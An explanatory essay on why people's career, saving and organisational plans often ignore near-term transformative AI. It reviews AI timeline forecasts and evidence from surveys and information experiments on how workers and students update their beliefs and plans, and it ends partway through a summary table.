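# Why plans for life, work and organisations often ignore the possibility of near-term transformative AI

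## What does it mean for a plan to ignore transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and daily life about as much as the industrial revolution did, but possibly much faster. Some forecasters give it a substantial chance of arriving within about ten years. Most people still choose careers, save money and run organisations assuming that the future will look much like the present. They may do so because holding conflicting beliefs is uncomfortable, because of other habits of mind, because they distrust claims that sound strange, or because they have sound reasons to leave their plans alone. Whether they are making a mistake is an open question.

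A 20-year-old deciding in late 2026 whether to train as a specialist doctor might expect to train for twelve years, practise independently from 2038, at 32, and retire in 2073, at 67. She would pay fees and go without a full salary for years before seeing the return. Her plan therefore depends on hospitals paying people well for specialist knowledge from 2038 to 2073, even if she has never made that forecast.

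In the simplest sense, her plan ignores transformative AI if it would be the same had she put the chance of transformative AI at zero. This is not yet a criticism of her, since she may have thought hard about AI and concluded that medicine is still her best choice.

### The terms

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is defined by its ability to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Either could arrive without the other. AGI might exist in 2035 and leave the student's plan intact for years, if the law still required a licensed doctor to sign every diagnosis. Systems well short of AGI might change hospitals so much that her speciality no longer resembled the one she chose. Forecasters themselves make the comparison with the industrial revolution. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario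 of the next few years, predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the coming decade than the industrial revolution did.

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI or AGI will arrive. People often shorten it to a single year, which may be the median, by which the forecaster gives even odds of arrival, or the mode, the single most likely year. When the distribution has a long tail of later dates, the median falls after the mode, sometimes by years. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to their scenario explaining that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians were somewhat later. Neither number is enough for the student, who wants to know how much probability falls before 2038, while she is still paying for her training, and how much falls between 2038 and 2073, while she is trying to earn back the cost.

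Someone has short timelines if they put substantial probability on transformative AI arriving within about ten years. There is no agreed threshold for "substantial", and it isn't clear that there should be one. A 10% chance matters much more to someone making a twelve-year commitment than to someone choosing a summer job.

### Where the forecasts stand

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts milestones inside AI companies. The main one in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's equivalent of AGI comes later, with an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August the group made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, and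 conceded that it had not been clear about this before. The dates are therefore too early for anyone who expects governments or companies to slow development.

The group then revised its forecast sharply in November. METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. The update focuses on the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best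 human researchers without AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The panellists forecast whether and when, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that such a system exists.

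Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs two questions about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. An older wording of the weaker one, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, lists four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass easily: a Turing test (passing for human in conversation), a test of common-sense language understanding, the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and an old Atari game. A system could pass all four without changing anything in a hospital. The stricter question also has four tests. According to the explainer *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, they include a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to identify the machine, and the robotic assembly of a model car. The stricter question therefore requires robotics, which the expert panel's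 definition leaves out.

The last column of the table gives the age the student reaches in the year concerned.

| Forecast | Milestone | Probability or date | Her age |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | 22, 24 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder, at the fastest feasible pace | Halstead: 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | 24, 29 |
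| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 | 21 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | 21 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median June 2028; middle half of the distribution November 2026 to March 2032 | 22 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | First general AI system | Median February 2033; middle half March 2029 to June 2041 | 27 |
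| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition, if it comes before 2100 | Experts' median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | 44 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones, and a company could automate its programming well before any system outperformed professionals in every office occupation. The panel and the Metaculus users also made their forecasts months before METR published its estimate. Some of the spread is real disagreement, which the newest evidence has not settled.

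Outsiders cannot easily judge how reliable METR's estimate is. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the AI Futures Project's revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. The technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, he finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's benchmark would predict. He uses little or no data from Anthropic,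 which has released less detail, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely, so the overall forecast is later. Adjusting for this gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), with even odds somewhere in the late 2050s. These estimates are crude because they combine medians of separate answers. But even on this forecast, the slowest in the table, there is roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by the year after the student qualifies and a better than even chance before she turns 60, which gives her little assurance of an undisturbed career.

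The same experts also compared AI's likely impact in 2040 with that of past technologies. On average they gave 35% to an impact comparable to electricity, 24% to one comparable to agriculture, and 11% to one on the scale of the rise of humans. These figures imply a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040 if a change as big as the industrial revolution is classed with agriculture, and 70% if it is classed with electricity. Both are well above the roughly 20% for AGI at about the same date, which suggests that many of the experts expect very large changes from AI that falls short of the panel's definition of AGI.

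The student therefore has no authoritative forecast to adopt. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reviewed forecasts from five groups of experts. It concluded that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion and that none of the forecasts is especially reliable.

### Four steps from forecast to action

Suppose that after reading all this she settles on a 30% chance of transformative AI before she qualifies. Settling on that forecast is the first of four steps she has to take before she does anything about it.

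The second step is relevance, meaning whether transformative AI, if it came, would change her own work and prospects. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that hospitals would then need far fewer specialists, the probability that AI undoes her career before it starts is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. Another student with the same AI forecast might believe that patients will always insist on a human doctor, put the second factor at 10%, and arrive at 3%, a fifth of the first student's estimate.

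The third step is to revise the plan. The student has to compare medicine with her alternatives in light of that 15%, but she can't decide from that number alone, because transformative AI might affect the alternatives just as much. Accountancy, for example, is no safer if the same systems can do accounts. The fourth step is to act on the revised plan, such as by applying elsewhere, borrowing less, or picking a course she can leave halfway with a useful degree. People can revise a plan in their heads and still follow the old one for years.

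She can stop updating at any of these steps, and stopping is not always a mistake. If she judges correctly that her own work is safe, she has no reason to go on to the third step. If she compares the alternatives and finds them worse, she can reasonably keep her plan.

### Four reasons for an unchanged plan

Imagine four students who receive the same offer of a place and all accept it.

One of them rejects the forecast. She thinks AI progress will stall, or puts the chance of transformative AI this century at a percent or two. (A student who has never come across the forecast will behave the same way without having rejected it.) A second accepts the forecast for society but not for herself. She expects AI to upend offices and banks, but pictures her own ward much as it is today. A third accepts it for herself but does not act on it. She would tell a friend that her speciality may well not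 exist by the time she qualifies, yet she enrols anyway, perhaps because the deadline was close or her parents had already paid the deposit.

The remaining student has worked out that the training is a good choice if AI develops slowly and no worse than her other options if it develops fast. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it counts on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. He was writing about preparing for superintelligence, but the same test applies to a choice of training.

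Real people don't fit neatly into these categories. A student may half believe the forecast, half assume it won't affect her, and happen to have a plan that would hold up fairly well.

The admissions office sees the same signed form from all four applicants. Each explanation makes that form about equally probable, so the form barely changes the relative odds of the explanations. Looking at more applicants does not help. If applications to medical schools hold steady in 2027, the applicants might all be sceptics, or they might all have weighed the forecasts carefully and decided to go ahead. The same holds for a pension fund that keeps its investments unchanged, or a company that renews its five-year strategy.

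The four can be told apart only by questioning them. Asking each student how likely she thinks transformative AI is will identify the sceptic. Asking separately about other people's work and her own will identify the student who exempts herself. The last two are harder to separate, since both believe the forecast and think it applies to them. They differ in whether they compared alternatives and in what news would change their minds. Their own accounts are weak evidence of whether they compared alternatives, because a person who never did can still produce a reason when asked.

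Researchers can learn more from an information experiment, a survey that gives randomly chosen respondents a fact or forecast and compares their later answers with everyone else's. They might recruit 2,000 applicants like the student and show a random half of them the expert panel's forecast. They would then ask all 2,000 for their probability of AGI by 2039, the income they expect and the course they intend to take, and check a year later which course each of them took. Because the groups were chosen at random, any difference between them beyond random variation comes from seeing the forecast. If the forecast changes the probabilities but not the expected incomes, updating probably stopped at relevance. If it changes both but not the intended courses, either the applicants did not carry their new beliefs into their plans or their plans already suited those beliefs.

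## Do people expect AI to change their own lives, and do their plans show it?

Many workers expect AI to cut jobs in their industry, but few say they are worried about losing their own. Researchers know less about what people do in response, and some of their findings conflict. Nearly all of this research concerns AI taking over particular jobs in the next few years, a much smaller change than a transformation of the whole economy.

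### What people think AI will be able to do

A Swedish survey comes closest to asking about transformative AI. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 adults between June and October 2024, a quarter of the random sample they had invited. They asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and asked those who said yes to choose a period. About 13% expected this within ten years, and 72% said it would never happen. More respondents expected a very large increase in unemployment, 28% within ten years and 41% at some point.

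Those answers are compatible, since AI could put many people out of work without being able to do every job. More oddly, 34% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, while only 28% expected machines that could do every job. A superintelligent machine might be unable to do physical jobs, so the two views don't strictly contradict each other, but many respondents probably didn't have one consistent view of the future.

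The 72% is weaker than a flat rejection of the expert forecasts, because respondents could only answer that AI would or would not have the effect. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance would reasonably choose "will not", and so would someone who thought it impossible. The Swedish question was also about jobs, which may have made people more sceptical. Fors Connolly and colleagues point to a survey of AI researchers in which the date for even odds was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations. The answers are also more than two years old.

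### Other people's jobs and one's own

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston surveyed American workers in December 2024 and December 2025, using a special module of the New York Fed's monthly survey, which has a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 household heads. Between the two surveys, the share of workers worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5% to just over 10% (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026, *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*). In the second survey, 60% expected AI-related layoffs or a fall in the number of workers in their industry, so at least four in five of those who expected cuts were not worried about their own jobs. The gap was widest in trade, manufacturing and transport, where 65% expected cuts in their industry and 3% were worried about their own jobs.

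Like the student who exempts herself from the forecast, these workers may partly be rating their own risks below other people's, as people tend to do. But everyone in an industry can correctly expect layoffs while having little to fear personally. If an industry of 100,000 people lays off 5,000, everyone who expected layoffs was right, but the average worker had only a 5% chance of being laid off. The workforce can even shrink without layoffs if employers don't replace people who retire. Many workers also expected AI to create jobs. In firm services, 15% were worried about their own job, but 54% expected new positions because of AI.

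To show that workers underrate their own risk, researchers would need a different pair of questions. They could ask each worker to estimate their own chance of losing their job and the chance for an average worker in the same industry, then check whether workers' estimates for themselves were lower overall. Asking about "layoffs" or "coworkers" in general doesn't work, because the chance that somebody loses a job grows with the number of people. If ten coworkers each have an independent 5% risk, the chance that at least one loses their job is about 40%.

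Some workers did change their minds quickly. In 2024, no respondents with a professional degree, such as a medical degree, were worried about losing a job to AI. A year later, more than 11% were. The share among people with doctorates rose from zero to 14%, but few respondents have doctorates, so a handful of answers can change that figure a lot.

*Shaping the Future of Work* (Bracha and Tang, 2025) found that about 10% of respondents in the December 2024 survey wave expected AI to worsen their finances within a year, and about 21% expected it to do so within one to five years. Someone who expects the harm only in the later period has no obvious reason to change this year's budget, but might have reason to reconsider a long degree.

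### Why "worried" and "a 20% chance" give different pictures

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 people in the United States over six quarterly waves, from December 2024 to March 2026. They asked respondents how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) in the next two years. The average answer was 20%, with an average of 25% among people who used generative AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

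The 20% from Hartley and colleagues and the 10% from Bracha and colleagues measure different things, so they don't show that Hartley and colleagues found twice as much fear. The 20% is an average of probabilities. The 10% is the share of workers who chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale when Bracha and colleagues gave them the statement "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI".

The same group of workers could produce both headline figures. If 50 out of 100 workers put their chance of losing their job at 2%, 40 put it at 30% and ten put it at 70%, the average is 20%. If only the last ten choose 4 or 5 on the worry scale, 10% are worried. The real answers are spread roughly this way. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, 53% of non-users and 40% of users put the chance below 5%, while 10% of users put it above 50%. The two surveys differ most in how they count people in the middle,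 who raise the average but may not call themselves worried.

Worry also depends on how bad losing the job would be. An electrician who could find other work within a week might calmly accept a 20% risk, while someone with a large mortgage might worry a lot about a 5% risk. The Boston statement also has no deadline, whereas Hartley and colleagues asked about a two-year period.

The samples differ too. Hartley and colleagues recruited from a commercial online panel and ended the survey for anyone who had never heard of generative AI. They left the question out of the first wave, and in the next four they asked it only of people who used AI at work. They asked everyone else only in March 2026, so the figure for non-users comes from a single wave.

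Gallup polled 23,717 US employees in February 2026, according to Project DISCO's *New research shows AI can complement workers, boost wages and expand opportunity*. It found that 18% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years.

A probability is more useful for planning than a level of worry, because a worker can weigh it against what losing the job would cost. But the 20% is probably not a careful forecast. Hartley and colleagues note that in 2024 workers in the New York Fed's survey gave an average 13% chance of losing their job within a year for any reason. That rate implies a risk of about 24% over two years, so the 20% would mean that AI alone accounts for most of the risk. Some respondents may also type a round number such as 50 when they have no idea, which raises the average.

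### Using AI, fearing it and losing a job to it

Among people who use AI at work, heavier users are more afraid of losing their jobs. Hartley and colleagues compared workers in the same broad occupation with similar demographic characteristics, and found that the reported chance of losing one's job was 3.2 percentage points higher for every ten extra hours of use a week. Nearly half of the less fearful users used AI for help with writing, compared with a third of the more fearful. The more fearful users were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and the design of technology.

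Hartley and colleagues suggest that workers learn what AI can replace by watching it do the core of their job. That is plausible, but the survey compares different people at one time, so it could also be that some workers, such as programmers, spend more hours mastering AI because they fear for their jobs.

Bracha and colleagues asked workers whether AI had made them feel more productive. Those who strongly agreed and those who strongly disagreed each had an estimated 6% chance of being worried about their job, compared with 21% for those who neither agreed nor disagreed. Many in this middle group had handed some of their tasks to AI without feeling that they got more done. Heavy users may therefore worry mainly when they see little benefit from AI, although neither survey tested this directly.

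Hartley and colleagues also looked for actual job losses. They compared occupations that language models could help with a lot and occupations they could help with little, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each additional ten percentage points of predicted AI use, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations. This fall could not be distinguished from chance, but the data rule out a relative fall of more than about 8%. They found no significant rise in the rate at which people went from work to unemployment or left the labour force.

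By contrast, one check using a measure of exposure from the AI company Anthropic found a statistically significant 11% fall in postings. Hartley and colleagues give this result less weight because Anthropic's measure relies largely on observed AI use, and firms that were already cutting costs may have adopted AI faster.

Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears "are not borne out", but this is true only of the period they studied. Their data on job postings end in February 2025 and their data on job losses in November 2025, while workers' predictions covered the two years after they were surveyed. Even the earliest predictions, from the survey wave of early 2025, cannot be fully checked until early 2027. The researchers accept that they cannot tell whether workers are foreseeing future losses or misreading their own experience.

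### Saving and retraining

Economists expect people who fear losing their income to save more, so that they can keep spending if it stops. They call this precautionary saving. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Expecting to Lose Your Job Makes You Save More* (2025), people who think they are likely to become unemployed do save more, and they are also more likely to take out unemployment insurance.

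Worry about AI seems to have the opposite association in the United States. Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026), in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, used the same two survey waves as Bracha and colleagues. After adjusting for income, recent saving and many other characteristics, workers who were worried about losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings over the next year.

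Chapleau and colleagues caution that these workers may already have been short of money, or may have expected to be. People can save as a precaution only if they have income to spare and some time before they lose their job. Of the workers who could no longer afford what they had bought the year before, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who still could. When they took this into account, the link between AI worry and lower saving became slightly smaller and less certain. Workers who were worried about AI and could no longer afford the previous year's purchases were the most likely to expect to save less.

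Workers said whether they *expected* to save a lower share, which is not quite the same as deciding to. Someone who thinks he will be laid off in the spring and have to live on his savings would also agree with the statement, but he would be predicting hardship rather than ignoring it.

In *Threats of AI?*, Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi report the usual precautionary pattern in Luxembourg, where workers who saw more risk from AI and other advanced technology paid more into voluntary pension plans. To test whether the fear caused the saving, they used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that affects saving only by changing people's fear. The effect came mainly from workers in groups that typically hold less stable positions. This is some evidence against financial strain as the whole explanation of the American result, since people in unstable work would probably have the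 least to spare. But Lee and colleagues studied contributions to one kind of plan in one small, rich country, while the Boston economists studied expectations about saving in general, so neither result refutes the other.

A pension contribution also isn't good evidence that someone is preparing for transformative AI. The money is usually locked up until retirement, and it protects the saver against a poorer old age if pensions still work much as they do now.

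The evidence on retraining is also mixed. In a survey of 18,000 workers in 16 countries, those who thought technology put their job at greater risk were more willing to retrain, according to the University of Oxford's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain*. Fewer people seem to have actually retrained. Luxembourg's statistics office found in 2025 that 68% of people who saw AI as an opportunity were taking a course or teaching themselves to use it, compared with 26% of those who saw it as a threat, according to Paperjam's *AI popular with young people in Luxembourg, concerning for elders*. Learning to use AI may make people more optimistic, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that fear stops people from learning. In the Boston survey of December 2024, about one worker in ten was confident of adapting to AI with training but not without it. Bracha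 and Tang found that a small minority of that group had received any.

### Students who change course

Students provide the clearest evidence of people changing plans because of AI. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports on a survey of 3,801 US college students, which Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, an education charity, ran in October 2025 for their 2026 study of higher education. The survey found that 16% had already changed their major or field of study because of AI's potential impact. Among students on bachelor's degrees, 42% had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing, as had 56% of those on the shorter associate degrees. The figure for technology students was 70%, according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026).

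Gallup recruited the students from an online panel that people choose to join, so the exact figures may not hold for all students. But other surveys found similar shares. About 10% of more than 9,500 first-year students told the education firm EAB that they had changed majors because of worries about AI and job security, according to WTOP News' *Q&A* (2026). In a British survey of 710 people at the start of their careers, 13% had changed their career plans because of AI, up from 10% a year earlier, according to Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI*.

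All of these surveys depend on the reasons students give. A vice president of Lumina says in the Los Angeles Times' *College students are in search of ‘AI-proof’ majors* (2026) that students have always switched subjects, usually for several reasons at once. A student who was already bored with computing might now cite AI when she leaves, so no survey can show how many of the 16% would have switched anyway.

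The same article describes Josephine Timperman, a 20-year-old in Ohio who switched from business analytics to marketing. She had noticed that AI could easily do the basic statistics and coding she was learning, and she wanted to develop skills in conversation and critical thinking instead. She kept analytics as a minor and plans a one-year master's degree in it. This is a sensible hedge if AI takes over only junior analysts' work, but it would protect her much less against AI that could do most intellectual work, including marketing.

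Many students seem to expect the milder change. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, surveyed 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth College, a selective American university, and found that 84% thought AI was changing the nature of jobs in their intended field rather than eliminating them. Students who believe this have good reason to learn to use AI, but not much reason to abandon their subject.

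The Gallup figures also don't show why the other students stayed, so they don't distinguish students who considered switching and decided against it from those who decided to switch but never did.

### Which of the four steps the studies measure

| Study | What people reported | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Fors Connolly and colleagues | Whether and when AI will bring large changes to society | Forecast |
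| Bracha and colleagues | Expected cuts in their industry; worry about their own job | Forecast for the industry; relevance |
| Hartley and colleagues | The chance of losing their own job to AI within two years | Forecast and relevance in one number |
| Chapleau and colleagues | Whether they expect to save a smaller share of earnings | Plan, or a prediction of hardship |
| Lee and colleagues | Contributions to voluntary pensions | Action |
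| Gallup | Thinking about a new field of study; having changed it | Plan; action |

None of these studies directly measures plans for transformative AI. The Swedish researchers asked about changes on that scale but not about respondents' own careers or savings. The American researchers asked about jobs and money, mostly over one or two years, but not about what people thought AI would eventually be able to do. A worker who tells Hartley and colleagues that his risk is 2% may think that AI will stall, that it will advance without affecting his job, or that it will take his job in the third year.

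## Do people change their plans when told that AI may transform work soon?

Ordinary surveys cannot easily separate those possibilities, because they record what people already believe. Information experiments can show what a new forecast changes. In four such experiments between 2022 and 2024, information about automation changed beliefs only modestly on average. In two of them, it also made some people more willing to train or to use AI, but none of the researchers checked later whether they had.

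### A date for transformative AI

Only one of the four experiments dealt with transformative AI by name. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The text gave the year as 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no timeline. All participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on policies such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

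According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, or support for a basic income, limits on automation or public funding for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the group that had not, but no difference in policy views. Zhang reported a similar result about policy in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022).

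UC Merced's news article *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people's estimates of when job losses would occur hardly changed either. It is inconsistent about worry, reporting in one passage that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, and in another that people who read about an imminent breakthrough were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about a distant one. The study's abstract supports the second version. The article also reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry by itself.

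This is odd, since a danger two years away ought to be more worrying than one 36 years away. Menon and Zhang suggest people may have found the distant date more credible. Suppose a respondent thinks the 2026 forecast has a 2% chance of being right and the 2060 forecast a 30% chance. The 2060 forecast would then raise her estimate of the risk more, even though the 2026 forecast describes a more urgent danger. The Swedish survey by Fors Connolly and colleagues gives this explanation some support. About twice as many respondents expected machines to be able to do every job eventually as expected this within ten years, though most did not expect it at all.

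Menon and Zhang did not test whether credibility explains the result. One difficulty with that explanation is that anyone over 31 at the time will be past 67 by 2060, so most working adults who believed that date had little reason to fear for their own jobs. They may have been thinking of their children, or the text may have reminded them of an unpleasant subject.

The result could also be partly luck. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. Suppose all three texts raised worry by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Comparing any one of the three groups with the fourth would then give a statistically significant result only about 40% of the time, so one text could easily show a significant effect while two equally worrying texts did not. Combining the three groups raises the chance to nearly 60%, which may be why the combined effect was clearer.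 Only a direct comparison of the 2060 group with the other two could show that the distant date was more worrying.

Menon and Zhang based their experiment on construal-level theory. According to the theory, as described in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, people think more abstractly about things that seem distant in time or space, unlikely, or remote from themselves. A nearer date might therefore make job loss feel more concrete. But an international group of laboratories tested the theory's basic predictions on 11,775 people and found only limited evidence for them, so Menon and Zhang had less reason to expect a large effect from the date than they might have thought.

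Menon and Zhang describe Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn", but some stubbornness was sensible here. The three groups read different dates, so if everyone had adopted the date they read, at least two groups would have been wrong. By late 2026 AI had not replaced workers across all those professions, so people who discounted the earliest date were right.

The experiment shows that one short text rarely persuades people to expect transformative AI soon. Because so few participants changed their expectations, it cannot show what people do once they are persuaded.

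### A share of all jobs

For *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI* (2025), Aoki, Park and colleagues surveyed full-time employees in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024, in jobs such as sales, administration, engineering and design. Their analysis covers 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese. About half read that, according to a well-known study, generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs in the future. The rest read the same sentence with 47% instead of 14%. Neither version included a date.

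Before and after reading it, everyone estimated the share of jobs that generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. The median first answers were 10%, 20% and 30%. Many people gave the same answer both times, including 59% of Japanese participants and 46% of American participants for the ten-year forecast.

Others moved towards the figure, but not far. If two Japanese workers gave the same ten-year estimate at first, and then one read 14% and the other 47%, a gap of 33 points, their new estimates would differ by only about 3.6 points on average. For two Americans, it would be about 2.3 points. The one-year forecasts moved even less, by about one point in Japan and less than that in the United States. Aoki and colleagues suggest that people rely more on experts when they are less sure of their own view. For the ten-year forecast, Americans who were not confident in their first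 answer moved about three times as far as those who were.

Respondents had good reasons not to change their answers much. The sentence they read did not name the study, and they had to guess when the replacement would happen. The original estimates measured how much work was exposed to automation, but Aoki and colleagues changed "exposed" to "replaced" because they thought respondents would find it clearer. A job exposed to automation can survive, for example if AI takes over only some of its tasks.

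In Japan, reading the larger figure seems to have made people more willing to use AI. Of those who read 47%, 75% wanted to use generative AI at work, compared with 70% of those who read 14%. Aoki and colleagues also report this result per point of change in people's forecasts, which makes it look bigger. They estimate that each one-point rise in the share of jobs people expected AI to replace within a year made them 4.9 percentage points more likely to want to use generative AI. The estimate is 2.2 points for five-year forecasts and 1.4 points for ten-year forecasts.

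All three estimates come from the same five-point difference, between 70% and 75%. Reading 47% instead of 14% raised the one-year forecast by about one point, the five-year forecast by 2.3 points and the ten-year forecast by 3.6 points, and multiplying each rise by its estimate gives about five points. The estimates depend on the assumption that the figure affected willingness only by changing people's forecasts of job replacement. The figure may instead have made AI seem more capable and therefore more useful. Because the figure changed forecasts so little, the estimates are also less reliable than their decimal places suggest.

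The larger figure did not measurably change Americans' willingness to use AI. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, suggests that Japan had more room to catch up, since 31% of the Japanese workers used generative AI privately, compared with 69% of the Americans. Aoki and colleagues left out people who already used generative AI at work and wanted to continue. Among the remaining Americans, 89% were willing to use it, so the figure could not have raised willingness much further.

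The information did not make people significantly more willing to learn about AI in either country. But that analysis left out anyone who was already doing so, which reduced the American sample to 532 people.

Some evidence suggests that American graduates became more pessimistic about demand for their own jobs when they expected AI to replace more jobs generally. They had taken the second of the four steps, from forecast to relevance, but there is no sign that they changed their plans. The evidence is weak because the result depends on Americans' one-year forecasts, which the figure barely changed.

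### A figure for one's own occupation

*Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) reports an experiment with 3,012 employed people in Germany, surveyed in May and June 2022. Each person estimated the share of core tasks in their own occupation that machines could do. A random group then saw the actual figure from a database run by the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, based on experts' ratings of each task.

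Before seeing the rating, 67.5% of respondents underestimated it and 21.4% overestimated it. The errors were largest in the highest-risk occupations. In occupations with a rating of at least 50%, the median rating was 75% but the median guess was 30%. In the other occupations, the median rating was 25% and the median guess was 20%.

Lergetporer and colleagues then asked people what share of the tasks in their own jobs machines could do. In highly automatable occupations, people who had not seen the rating said 30% on average, and those who had seen it said 43%, still far below the typical rating. A worker may know that her job involves unusual tasks, but the workers in an occupation cannot all have jobs that are harder to automate than the occupation's average. Either many workers' estimates were still too low or the ratings were too high. The ratings could be wrong for particular workers,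 because they are calculated as if people spent equal time on each core task.

The information also changed what people said they would do. Among people in highly automatable occupations, it raised the stated likelihood of taking further training within two years by 4.6 percentage points, from 37.6%, and the likelihood of retraining for a different occupation by 5.2 points. They were also willing to give up a larger share of their wages while they trained. In less automatable occupations, where the rating surprised people less, neither likelihood changed significantly. The difference between the two groups is less certain than the effects in highly automatable occupations, because it is no longer statistically significant once Lergetporer and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons they made.

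The effect on training came entirely from people under 60. Workers close to Germany's retirement age of 67 have little time to earn back the cost of new skills, so they had good reason not to change their plans.

Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, also gave workers a figure for their own occupation, but got a different result. They asked 4,284 American workers and jobseekers aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job, or not find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was about 35%. Half of the sample then saw the average answer that people in their occupation had given to a similar question in 2020. Some read that the figure came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it reflected the opinions of people in similar jobs, but the source made little difference.

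Among people who saw no figure, those most afraid of automation had considerably stronger intentions to retrain, change occupation or join a union than those with no fear at all. But when Golin and Rauh changed the information people had, they found no significant effect on intentions to retrain or change occupation.

The correlation may therefore have had another cause, such as age. Young workers were more afraid of automation than older ones, and they also have more years to benefit from retraining. The 16-country survey that linked fear of technology to willingness to retrain has the same problem.

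Workers who were shown a higher risk than they had expected did favour higher income taxes, a more generous basic income and more public funding for adult training. They were also more likely to say they would join a union. When the risk they were shown was 50 to 100 points above their own estimate, their preferred average tax rate rose by 4 percentage points. These workers responded to the information by looking for protection in their current jobs and from the state, which may be more realistic than retraining for someone with a family and no savings.

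Using AI does not seem to frighten people much either. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Trying generative AI did not raise participants' sense of personal risk and made them more positive about the technology, although they also became more supportive of progressive social policy.

### Do people respond more to facts about their own occupation?

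| Experiment | Information | Effect on beliefs or worry | Effect on intentions for one's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | A year for transformative AI | Little difference between years; more concern in the three groups combined | None reported |
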